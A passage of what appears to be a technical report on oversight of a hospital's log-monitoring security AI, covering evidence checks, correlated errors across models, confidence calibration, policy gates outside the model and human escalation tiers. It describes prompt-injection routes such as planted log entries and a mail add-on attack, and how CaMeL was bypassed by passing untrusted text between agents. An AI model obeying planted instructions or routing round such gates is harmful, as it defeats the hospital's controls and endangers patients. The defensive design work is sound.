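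A major limitation of tracing is that it can confirm every cited entry without showing that the activity was malicious. For example, 41 GB may have left the building because IMG-02 was running a scheduled backup, and the AI may have left out an entry that pointed to the backup. The verifier can reduce this risk by fetching every log entry about IMG-02 for that hour, including those the AI did not cite. It still can't detect a false entry that an intruder wrote into the log, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not establish that evidence is true.

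### Consulting a different sensor

CISA suggests training staff in industrial plants to compare an AI's output with other sources, such as temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. In the hospital, the firewall can serve as the other source. It counts outgoing traffic separately from the server's own log, so an intruder who falsifies the log doesn't change the firewall's count.

However, the firewall would show 41 GB leaving the building whether the cause was a backup or a theft. The backup schedule is more useful here because it distinguishes between the two. The hospital should therefore choose its additional sources based on which kinds of false alarm each could reveal.

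Canale's simulation gives some support for combining sources. The best method of linking signals through shared people, devices and services raised the share of multi-system attacks found from 62 to 81 per cent, within the same limit of ten false alarms a day. But the simulation recorded every system and supplied the tables needed to connect them. On a set of real login records from a single source, Canale's methods found the test intruders within the limit only once.

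Sensors can also share faults. If the firewall and the server take the time from the same faulty clock, both will place the transfer outside the backup window. Gaps in coverage are another danger. A sensor that doesn't monitor IMG-02 raises no alarm about it, and a poorly written rule may treat the lack of an alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Asking a second model

A second language model can review a record cheaply and check claims that fixed rules can't. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, as in the last row of the table above.

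*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

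Buying the second model from another company doesn't solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90 per cent of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

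$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\rho}$ is their average correlation. Three judges with an average correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), seven models were equivalent to about 2.6.

A reviewer is more independent when it is a very different kind of model. When Hossain and colleagues paired leading models with small open ones, the correlation fell to 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and in a majority vote, a mixed panel of eleven models did slightly worse than the three leading models alone. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose a reviewer. They measured how much structure two models' answers share by compressing the answers together.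 Across 38 models, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs.

People may be even more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Those models were from the GPT-4o generation, but the newer results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the problem persists.

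Agreement among one model's repeated answers is weak evidence too. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. Newer models may have a much lower error rate, but repeating a question still won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

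A second model can still find things that the first one missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of these reviews with one by a strong model from another company raised the figure to 56.7 per cent. Two reviews by the outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than its independence. In the chemical plant, having a weak model review its own proposals did not help. The plant stopped in 15 scenarios with the review and 13 without it.

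None of these studies measured how often two models share errors on security alarms. The hospital can measure this by showing the second model past alarms that investigators found to be false and counting how many it passes. If it passes closer to 50 per cent of them than 5 per cent, it adds little.

### Dry runs

A dry run simulates an action and shows the predicted changes before anyone carries it out, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. For IMG-02, a separate program with a read-only account looks up the switch settings, which the AI isn't allowed to see, and lists every connection that isolation would cut. The program finds open sessions from two operating theatres. The AI had predicted disruption only for radiology, because the inventory lists radiology as the responsible department.

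A dry run does not show whether IMG-02 is compromised. It can also miss a connection that is idle at the time, such as one used by a job that collects scans at 04:00, and its result is out of date as soon as another theatre opens a scan.

In a more ambitious version, Vyas and Mercangöz used a simulator to predict the next 30 minutes with and without the proposed command. One set-up rejected a command if it would cross a safety limit, or if it would reduce the plant's safety margin much more than doing nothing would. Comparing the command with doing nothing is useful because inaction also has consequences. But the simulator was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the AI and the checks ran. A hospital has neither advantage. It can forecast which screens will go blank if it isolates the server, but what happens if it leaves the server connected depends on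 the intruder.

### What a stated confidence is worth

The record gives a confidence of 0.85. If the AI is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 recommendations with that figure turn out to be right. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right recommendation and 0 for a wrong one.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Someone who guessed every answer and always stated 25 per cent would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. So some models can state their confidence usefully, at least on questions like these.

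Stated confidence was much less reliable in other tests. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) used a hard test on which its main models answered only 16 to 29 per cent of questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge an author's age from written answers. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the model was right or tended to be higher when the model was wrong.

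A model may contain useful information about its accuracy even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but had almost no relation to the models' stated confidence. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the signal made calibration four to seven times better. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which the hospital could have because it runs its own model.

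Otherwise, the hospital has to compare past confidence figures with what investigators found. If the AI stated 0.85 for all 1,094 of the detector's alarms, it would be right 95 times and have a poor Brier score of 0.66. If it stated 0.087 every time, it would be calibrated and score 0.079, but the figure wouldn't help decide which alarm to investigate first. The hospital must therefore also check that true alarms get higher figures than false ones.

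### Why a written explanation is not evidence

The free-text message about IMG-02 gave reasons for its recommendation, but it would have read just as well if the server had been running a backup. A check raises the chance that an alarm is right only if true alarms pass it more often than false ones. A language model can write a fluent explanation for either, so the mere presence of an explanation leaves that chance at about 8.7 per cent.

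Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't add new information either, because it works from the same logs. It can repeat the same misreading, with reasons a reviewer may find persuasive. The study of authors' ages describes its six models' explanations of their own answers as "non-corrective". CISA encourages operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI reaches its outputs, but considers it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for industrial systems.

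An explanation is still useful as a list of claims to check. Suppose the AI adds that the transfer "matches no scheduled backup". The verifier can check the backup schedule for evidence, which the AI's claim does not provide because the AI has no access to the schedule.

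## Policy rules enforced outside the model

The verifier has found the log entries behind the IMG-02 record, and the dry run has shown that isolating the server would cut off two operating theatres. The policy gate then checks the record against the hospital's written rules to determine whether the hospital permits the action, and returns allow, ask a person, or deny.

### How the gate reaches a verdict

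Policy gates usually use attribute-based access control. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) describes rules that refer to attributes, meaning facts about the requester, the target and the circumstances. One of its examples lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records. When a nurse practitioner joins cardiology, they get access as soon as the hospital records the new job, without anyone editing the rule. In older designs, an administrator lists the people who may open each file, or gives each person a role with fixed permissions.

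The guide, which NIST published for US government agencies, also names the parts of such a system. In the hospital they work in this order:

1. The recommendation record arrives at the policy enforcement point, a program between the queue and the isolation script. The script accepts commands from nowhere else.
2. The enforcement point sends the request to the policy decision point, which evaluates the rules.
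3. The decision point collects attributes from policy information points. The queue's log shows which account submitted the record, the inventory shows whether IMG-02 is a clinical server, and the approvals log shows who has approved the action.
4. The decision point loads the current rules from the policy store. Administrators write and test those rules through a policy administration point, where the AI has no account.
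5. The decision point returns a verdict. The enforcement point then releases the record to the executor, sends it to a person, or blocks it.

The gate should take only the proposed action and the target from the AI's record. If it also relied on the AI to state whether IMG-02 is clinical, an intruder could change the gate's decision by planting a false statement in a log.

### Five rules for the hospital

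```
1  DENY    any action
   IF      the verifier has not confirmed the evidence
   OR      the record has expired

2  DENY    isolate_server
   IF      the target is a clinical server
   UNLESS  a clinician has approved this record

3  DENY    isolate_server
   IF      3 or more servers went offline this way in the past hour
   UNLESS  the head of security has approved this record

4  ALLOW   isolate_server
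   IF      the requester is the log-monitoring AI
   AND     the record includes a tested undo command

5  ALLOW   block_address
   IF      the requester is the log-monitoring AI
   AND     the address is outside the hospital
   AND     no medical equipment supplier uses it
```

A DENY rule overrides an ALLOW rule, and if no ALLOW rule applies, the gate denies the request. If a missing approval is the only obstacle, the verdict is "ask".

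Suppose the AI recommends isolating two servers at 02:55. One is IMG-02, and the other is MENU-01, which stores the kitchen's menus.

| Rule | IMG-02 | MENU-01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence confirmed, record still valid: no denial | Evidence confirmed, record still valid: no denial |
| 2 | Clinical, and no clinician has approved: denial | Not clinical: no denial |
| 3 | No servers isolated in the past hour: no denial | No servers isolated in the past hour: no denial |
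| 4 | Allows | Allows |
| Verdict | Ask a clinician | Allow |

A clinician approves the IMG-02 record at 03:05. The gate fetches the attributes again and re-evaluates every rule. Rule 2 no longer blocks the action, so the gate allows it. If the approval had come at 03:30, rule 1 would have denied the request because the record expired at 03:25. The script isolates MENU-01 without asking anyone, which the hospital accepts because the worst likely result is breakfast being served late.

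The AI may also propose `disable_account`, which is on its list of actions. No rule allows it, so the gate denies it by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The gate should alert the analyst on duty whenever this happens, because a blocked recommendation can help an intruder.

Checking every request afresh takes time, and Hu and colleagues note that a system can fetch attributes in advance or store copies of them. At the hospital, an hour-old record of which department a server belongs to is rarely wrong. But approvals and the number of isolated servers can change within seconds, so the gate has to look them up for every request.

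Administrators would write the rules in a policy language such as Cedar, which Amazon developed, or Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent. Cedar denies by default and lets a forbid rule override a permit rule, as the hospital wants. But it returns only "allow" or "deny", so the hospital would have to evaluate a denied request a second time as if the approval existed. If the second result is "allow", only the approval is missing. Rego rules can return "ask" directly, but administrators then have to write the default denial and the order of precedence themselves.

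### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a boundary

The hospital could also put rule 2 in the AI's instructions. This is worth doing because the AI would probably make fewer proposals that the gate has to stop, but the hospital would still need the gate. *AI Is Not Your Policy Engine (And That's a Good Thing)* distinguishes guidance from enforcement: a prompt describes what its writer wants the model to do, but cannot guarantee what the model is allowed to do.

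Testers can also check a rule enforced outside the model more thoroughly than one the model enforces itself. The verdict on `isolate_server` depends on eight yes-or-no facts, so a tester can run all 256 combinations. The results then hold for any model and any log entry, as long as the facts are right. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule.

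OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives similar advice in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which traces damaging actions to an AI having more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. In its example, an assistant summarises email through an add-on that can also send it, so an attacker's message could make the assistant forward private mail. The developer could prevent this by choosing an add-on that only reads mail, logging in with read-only permission, or requiring the user to press "send". OWASP also advises developers to make the systems that receive an AI's requests check that each one is authorised, instead of relying on the model to decide what it may do.

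Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list. Prompt injection stayed first, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. It advises assuming that attackers will eventually get past a model's instructions, and limiting what the model can do when that happens. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help organisations enforce such limits while an agent is running.

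### Trials of Progent and CaMeL

Researchers have tested two defences that enforce limits outside the model. Both protect agents that hold credentials and act on their own, so they address a harder problem than the one the hospital faces.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a gate between an agent and its tools. Each rule allows or forbids a tool with particular arguments, such as sending a Slack message only to Alice. The gate checks the rules that forbid calls first, and it blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model drafts the first rules from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. The model then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

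Those changes are a weak point, because by then the drafting model may have read a planted instruction. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The new policy can then remove permissions, but adding one requires approval, either from a person or through a setting the user has chosen. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the new policy with the old one.

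CaMeL separates an agent's plan from the data the agent reads. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and can check rules before every tool call. An instruction planted in an email can change the second model's summary of that email, but it cannot add a step to the program.

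| Trial | Attacks that succeeded without the defence | With the defence | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent on Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% | About the same |
| CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | Substantially fewer |
| CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, average of five models | No attacks in this test | No attacks in this test | 21.6 percentage points fewer |

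Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the fall in the attack success rate to 1.0 per cent reflects how well the model drafted the rules. Attacks succeeded 2.5 per cent of the time when Progent kept the first set of rules throughout, and none succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every added permission. Only 6 per cent of the changes added a permission, so this review did not require constant approvals.

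Scores for task completion under attack can be too low on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that some of the benchmark's planted instructions overwrite information that the task needs. In one case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill, so no agent could complete the task, however good its defence.

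The October 2026 figures for CaMeL show a greater loss of task performance than earlier accounts did. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and also ran AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. All five models completed fewer AssetOpsBench tasks with CaMeL, and the loss was 13.4 percentage points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One cause is that the planning model must write its whole program before seeing any data.

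The strongest models also had less to gain from CaMeL. Without it, attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that a well-trained model needs no outside defence, because these results may not carry over to real attacks. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and testers who adapted their attacks have broken every leading model they tried. The hospital's stronger reason to use CaMeL is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

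CaMeL's protection failed between agents. Each agent kept untrusted text away from its own planning model, but a coordinating agent could paste that text into its instructions to another agent, which then treated it as a trusted request. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped them all by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, which lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points. The hospital would face the same problem if it replaced its isolation script with an AI that read the whole recommendation record as instructions. The script avoids this by using only the action and target fields.

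Neither defence would make the hospital's recommendations correct. Progent checks tool calls but not an agent's written output. With CaMeL, a false log entry could still lead the second model to conclude that IMG-02 is compromised, and the program would then follow the branch that recommends isolation. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules about where data may go, so their trials tested only the separation of plan from data.

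Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found that combining a gate that controls execution with a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, cut unsafe executions from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. The combination also refused 11.1 per cent of legitimate tasks.

### Harm that the rules allow

A gate that checks requests one at a time can approve several that are harmful in combination. Suppose the hospital has a standby imaging server, IMG-03, which the inventory lists as non-clinical because no clinician uses it directly. At 02:30 the AI recommends isolating IMG-03, and the gate allows it. Half an hour later a clinician approves the isolation of IMG-02, believing that the standby will take over. Both decisions followed the rules, but with both servers isolated, nobody can open a scan. A sixth rule could deny isolation when a server's standby is offline, but only if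 someone has thought of the problem and recorded which server backs up which.

Harmful content can also pass through permitted steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that plans to find a company report, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website hosting the report can put a malicious message in it, and the agent will deliver the message without departing from its plan. In the hospital, an intruder could trick the AI into recommending the isolation of healthy non-clinical servers. Rule 3 would limit the damage to three servers an hour, which fits OWASP's view that rate limits reduce harm without preventing it.

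Rules and attributes also go out of date. If the kitchen starts storing patients' allergies on MENU-01 and nobody updates the inventory, the gate will still isolate the server without approval, and the kitchen may prepare breakfast without the allergy list. Rule 2 would still be correct, but the inventory it relies on would be wrong. Hu and colleagues count validating, updating and retiring rules as routine work in running such a system. The hospital could give each server's classification a review date and have the gate treat any server with an overdue review as clinical.

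A rule can also be wrong for a situation its writers did not foresee. Suppose malicious software is spreading between the imaging servers and has disabled the phones, so nobody can reach a clinician. Rule 2 then blocks an isolation that any clinician would want. An exception for cases where nobody replies would fix this, but it would give an attacker a reason to disable the phones.

The gate can check only the information it receives. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a rule about clicks would make little sense for agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, because those show what the agent is trying to do. Requests are easier to check at the hospital's gate because `isolate_server` already names the effect. If staff later let an AI click through the firewall's settings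 page, these five rules would not cover those clicks.

### Who should write the rules

Administrators usually start from a policy in ordinary language, which Hu and colleagues warn can be ambiguous and hard to turn into rules a machine can enforce. For example, "No one may isolate a clinical server without a clinician's approval" leaves it unclear whether the appointment system is clinical. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that writing them by hand is error-prone.

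Writing every rule by hand is impractical for a general-purpose agent, such as the coding assistant Parkinson and colleagues describe, because the right permissions change with each request. Progent's results suggest that a model can draft useful rules instead. The attack success rate stayed below 5 per cent with every drafting model Shi and colleagues tried. A model can still draft rules that are too strict, much as Noyan's model withheld permissions that some tasks needed.

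The hospital's AI is different because it proposes the same few actions every night. Its five rules are few enough for administrators and clinicians to write and test themselves, and a mistake in one could interrupt an operation. A language model could still help by drafting rules from the written policy, listing ambiguous cases and suggesting tests. This model should not be the AI that makes the recommendations, because it would then be drafting its own limits. It also should not read the logs, where an intruder can plant instructions.

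Progent can also combine the model's rules with fixed, human-written rules that apply to every task. The gate evaluates the fixed rules first and uses the model's rules only for requests that the fixed rules leave undecided, so the model's rules can never permit something that a fixed rule forbids.

A person should approve rule changes that remove permissions as well as those that add them. Progent assumes that removing permissions is always safe, which holds for an agent that might send private email to a stranger. The hospital should not copy that assumption, because its AI proposes defensive actions. For example, a new rule that forbids isolating IMG-02 during backups removes a permission, and it would help an intruder who is copying files from IMG-02. Before a change takes effect, the solver can find a request that the new rules would treat differently, to show the administrator what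 the change does.

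## Deciding which recommendations go to whom

When the policy gate returns "ask a person", the workflow must specify which person to ask. The hospital's rules already require a clinician's approval to isolate IMG-02, while isolating the kitchen's MENU-01 needs no approval. The hospital has to decide who, if anyone, must approve each action the AI can propose before an alarm goes off.

### Sorting actions into classes

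The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, advises organisations to classify an AI's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, lists factors that raise impact and likelihood. Impact grows with the sensitivity of the data and the number of processes that depend on the system. Errors become more likely when the task is complex, when the AI plans its own steps, and when it reads material that outsiders can influence. The hospital's AI has a simple task, but it reads logs that intruders can write to.

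Reversibility is easy to misjudge. IMDA points out that a change may be hard to undo if it triggers an obligation, such as a contract. The hospital can reconnect IMG-02 in a second, but a surgeon will still have gone ten minutes without a scan. The hospital therefore has to consider whether it can undo the effects of a change, as well as whether it has a working undo command.

| Action and target | Harm if the AI is wrong | Undoing it | Who decides |
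|---|---|---|---|
| `block_address`, an outside address that no equipment supplier uses | A website stops loading | Seconds | A pre-authorised rule |
| `isolate_server`, MENU-01 | Breakfast is late | Seconds | A pre-authorised rule, with a notice to the analyst |
| `disable_account`, an office worker | One person cannot work | Minutes | The analyst on duty |
| `isolate_server`, IMG-02 | Surgeons lose their scans | Seconds for the server; the effect on a patient may be permanent | A clinician |
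| `erase_server`, any server | Data since the last backup is gone | Impossible | The head of security and the department that owns the data |

The hospital's current rules deny `disable_account` and `erase_server`, so it would need new rules before anyone could approve either action. The notice for MENU-01 follows documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that sorts actions into autonomous, notify and approve tiers. The analyst doesn't have to approve the isolation but can reverse it.

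A specialist can catch errors that an analyst can't see. The clinician may know that an operation is under way, but probably can't tell whether the 41 GB that left IMG-02 was a theft or a backup, so the analyst should add an opinion on the alarm before the record reaches the clinician.

Two people must approve erasing a server because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. The erasure can wait until morning for the second approval, since isolating the server has already contained the intruder.

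In a case IMDA describes, the business software company Dayos sorted its own IT support tickets in this way. It scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 per cent of tickets, such as password resets, go to an AI agent that acts once the user confirms. Another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, need an engineer's approval after the agent has diagnosed the fault. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case shows that a company can run such a scheme, and IMDA reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees. But IMDA gives no error rates, so the case doesn't show whether Dayos put the boundaries in the right places.

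### Who sets the boundaries

The six agencies say that system designers or operators, not the AI, must decide when an action needs human approval. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) provides evidence for this. The study gave eight language models decisions with known answers, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate it to a person.

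The models needed very different levels of accuracy before they would act. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at 53 per cent accuracy, and the smaller GPT-5-nano at 91 per cent. On the fitted trend, two other models would escalate more than half the time even at 100 per cent accuracy. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Telling GPT-5-mini how heavily to weigh errors relative to escalation, and letting it reason for longer, raised its share of correct choices from 65 to 87 per cent. Newer models may do better, but if a hospital let its AI decide when to escalate, each model update could change the escalation policy.

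The agencies also want systems to stop and escalate to a person when a situation is uncertain. They recommend that several AI agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Relying on agents alone for moderate stakes looks weak because language models tend to make the same errors. Until the hospital has measured how often its own models make the same errors on security alarms, an analyst is the safer choice for approving moderate-stakes actions.

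Singapore's framework is more specific about what should trigger a review. IMDA's January 2026 version lists high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and any limits users set, such as a maximum purchase. It also suggests matching the form of the decision to the case, since a reviewer may only need to approve or reject a simple request but may do better to edit a complicated plan. The May version adds that reviewers can be required to justify high-risk decisions in writing.

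Australia's Digital Transformation Agency allows a looser arrangement in its addendum to the government's AI technical standard. Agencies must keep a human either "in the loop", approving steps, or "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. The addendum suggests enabling intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions and documenting escalation pathways. Watching is enough for MENU-01, where the analyst can reconnect the server. The six agencies' demand for prior approval suits `erase_server` better, because the data would be gone before anyone watching could intervene.

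Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, summarised on the website of the security training organisation SANS, records these decisions in one table with a row for each security workflow. It divides actions into reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting, and gives each kind its own level of autonomy. To decide whether an AI can act alone, Zeltser compares how far the damage from a mistake would spread with how fast someone could reverse it. Making an action reversible can therefore justify less review. For example, an AI that moves suspected phishing emails to a recoverable quarantine needs less supervision than one that deletes them.

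Under the matrix's definitions, an AI is advisory only if a person carries out what it recommends. The hospital's AI holds no credentials, but when it recommends isolating MENU-01, the server goes offline without anyone's involvement. Zeltser's test for acting alone should therefore apply to the rule that isolates the server. The hospital can also copy the matrix's expiry dates. The rule for MENU-01 could lapse after six months, and the decision could return to the analyst sooner if the AI is wrong twice in a quarter or the hospital changes the model.

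### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents some wrong actions, but it takes time and blocks some right ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on six quantities:

- $p$, the chance that a recommendation is wrong
- $r$, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches
- $L$, the loss from a wrong action
- $C$, the cost of the review
- $f$, the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects
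- $B$, the loss from each of those rejections

Without a review, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the hospital pays $C$, still suffers the wrong actions that the reviewer misses, and loses the benefit of the right ones that the reviewer rejects. The review reduces the total if

$$pL > C + p(1-r)L + (1-p)fB$$

Subtracting $p(1-r)L$ from both sides gives

$$p\,r\,L > C + (1-p)\,f\,B$$

Suppose 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and a wrong action costs $50,000. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. Each review costs $40, and each mistaken rejection costs $2,000. The left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 50,000, or $600. The right side is 40 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 2,000, or $138, so the review saves $462 on average. If a wrong action costs only $2,000, the left side falls to $24 and the review costs more than it saves. The review breaks even when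 a wrong action costs $11,500.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, calculates review cost from reviewers' time and hourly pay. The catch rate is harder to determine. The 60 per cent used here is only an assumption, but in the $50,000 case the review would pay for itself at any catch rate above 13.8 per cent.

For MENU-01, the small loss from a mistake matters more than the AI's accuracy. Even after an independent second check, 37 per cent of the hospital's alarms were false. If $p$ is 0.37 and the other figures stay the same, a review is worthwhile when a wrong isolation costs more than about $460, so the hospital can skip the review only if a late breakfast costs less than that.

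The formula is related to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines. Under Chow's rule, a machine should withhold its answer when the chance that its best guess is right falls below a threshold set by the costs of errors and of withholding. If a reviewer never makes mistakes, $r$ is 1 and $f$ is 0, so the formula reduces to $p > C/L$. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that escalating whenever confidence is below $1 - C/L$ then gives the lowest expected cost, provided the confidence is well calibrated. With the $50,000 loss, a perfect reviewer should see every recommendation below 99.92 per cent confidence, while the fallible reviewer in the example should see only those below about 99.5 per cent.

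*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for fallible reviewers in a different way. In its model, a junior AI agent can pass a task to a senior one that is right with probability $q$. When escalating would no longer save the junior agent any work, it should escalate if its confidence is below $q - \gamma/L$, where $\gamma$ is the cost of escalation. The hospital's reviewer is right 94.3 per cent of the time and the AI is right 98 per cent of the time, so this rule would leave the decision to the AI, which is the opposite of the review formula's answer.

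The two results differ because the junior agent's rule assigns the same loss to every mistake, while in the hospital's example the loss from a wrong action is 25 times the loss from a mistaken rejection. Avoiding a few wrong actions is then worth making more mistakes overall, so a reviewer can be less accurate than the AI and still be useful.

The review formula uses averages, so it handles rare disasters poorly. If a recommendation to erase a server has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $1 million, a review would save an expected $60 and cost about $140, so the formula would skip the review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* instead has an agent escalate if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a limit, so high confidence can't cancel out the other two conditions. That rule is better for erasures, because nobody can establish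 a 1 in 10,000 error rate from a few hundred past cases, and an attacker who plants a false log entry can make an error almost certain on a particular night. The hospital can use the formula for actions whose effects it can undo.

### More recommendations than reviewers can read

Suppose the hospital extends the AI to laptops, email accounts and medical devices, and the AI then makes 400 recommendations a day. Two reviewers working eight hours each have 960 minutes between them, or 2.4 minutes for each recommendation. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can complete 160 and must leave 240 unreviewed.

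At an error rate of 2 per cent, about eight of the 400 recommendations are wrong. Six-minute reviews of 160 chosen at random would catch about two of the eight. Reviewing all 400 for 2.4 minutes each would catch more if the catch rate stayed above 24 per cent, but reviewers would also have more chances to reject correct recommendations. The hospital can do better than both methods by choosing which 160 to review. For each recommendation, it can estimate the loss that a review would prevent, subtract the expected loss from a mistaken rejection, and divide the result by the minutes required. It can then send the recommendations with the highest results to reviewers.

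If the hospital's recommendations divided in the same proportions as Dayos's tickets, rules would settle 240 and people would review 160, leaving no spare capacity. Requiring two people to review each of the riskiest 40 would raise the total to 200 reviews, or 20 hours of work. A burst of alarms at 03:00 would also create a backlog, even if the daily average was within capacity.

Much of the research on this problem is called learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) points out that the classical approach applies a fixed penalty to each referral and assumes that the person answers immediately. When referrals wait in a queue, each one also delays those behind it.

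Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold should change with the review queue. In their model, a system passes an answer to a person if the expected harm from an error exceeds the combined burden of the review and the delay it adds. The AI therefore keeps more cases when the queue is long. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when reviewers could answer each question before the next one arrived, but it mattered greatly when they were slower.

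Suppose a new six-minute review at the hospital would hold up 20 waiting records, and each minute of delay costs $1 per record. The delay raises the cost of the review from $40 to $160 and the break-even loss from $11,500 to $21,500.

However, the hospital shouldn't adopt the part of Saketos and colleagues' policy that gives the AI's answer without review when the queue is full. That may be acceptable for exam questions, but an intruder could flood the hospital's queue with false alarms until a harmful recommendation went through. The hospital should always hold "ask" recommendations for review, even when the queue is full. It can put clinical servers at the front of the queue, limit how many records one source of alarms can create, and call in another reviewer when the backlog passes a set length.

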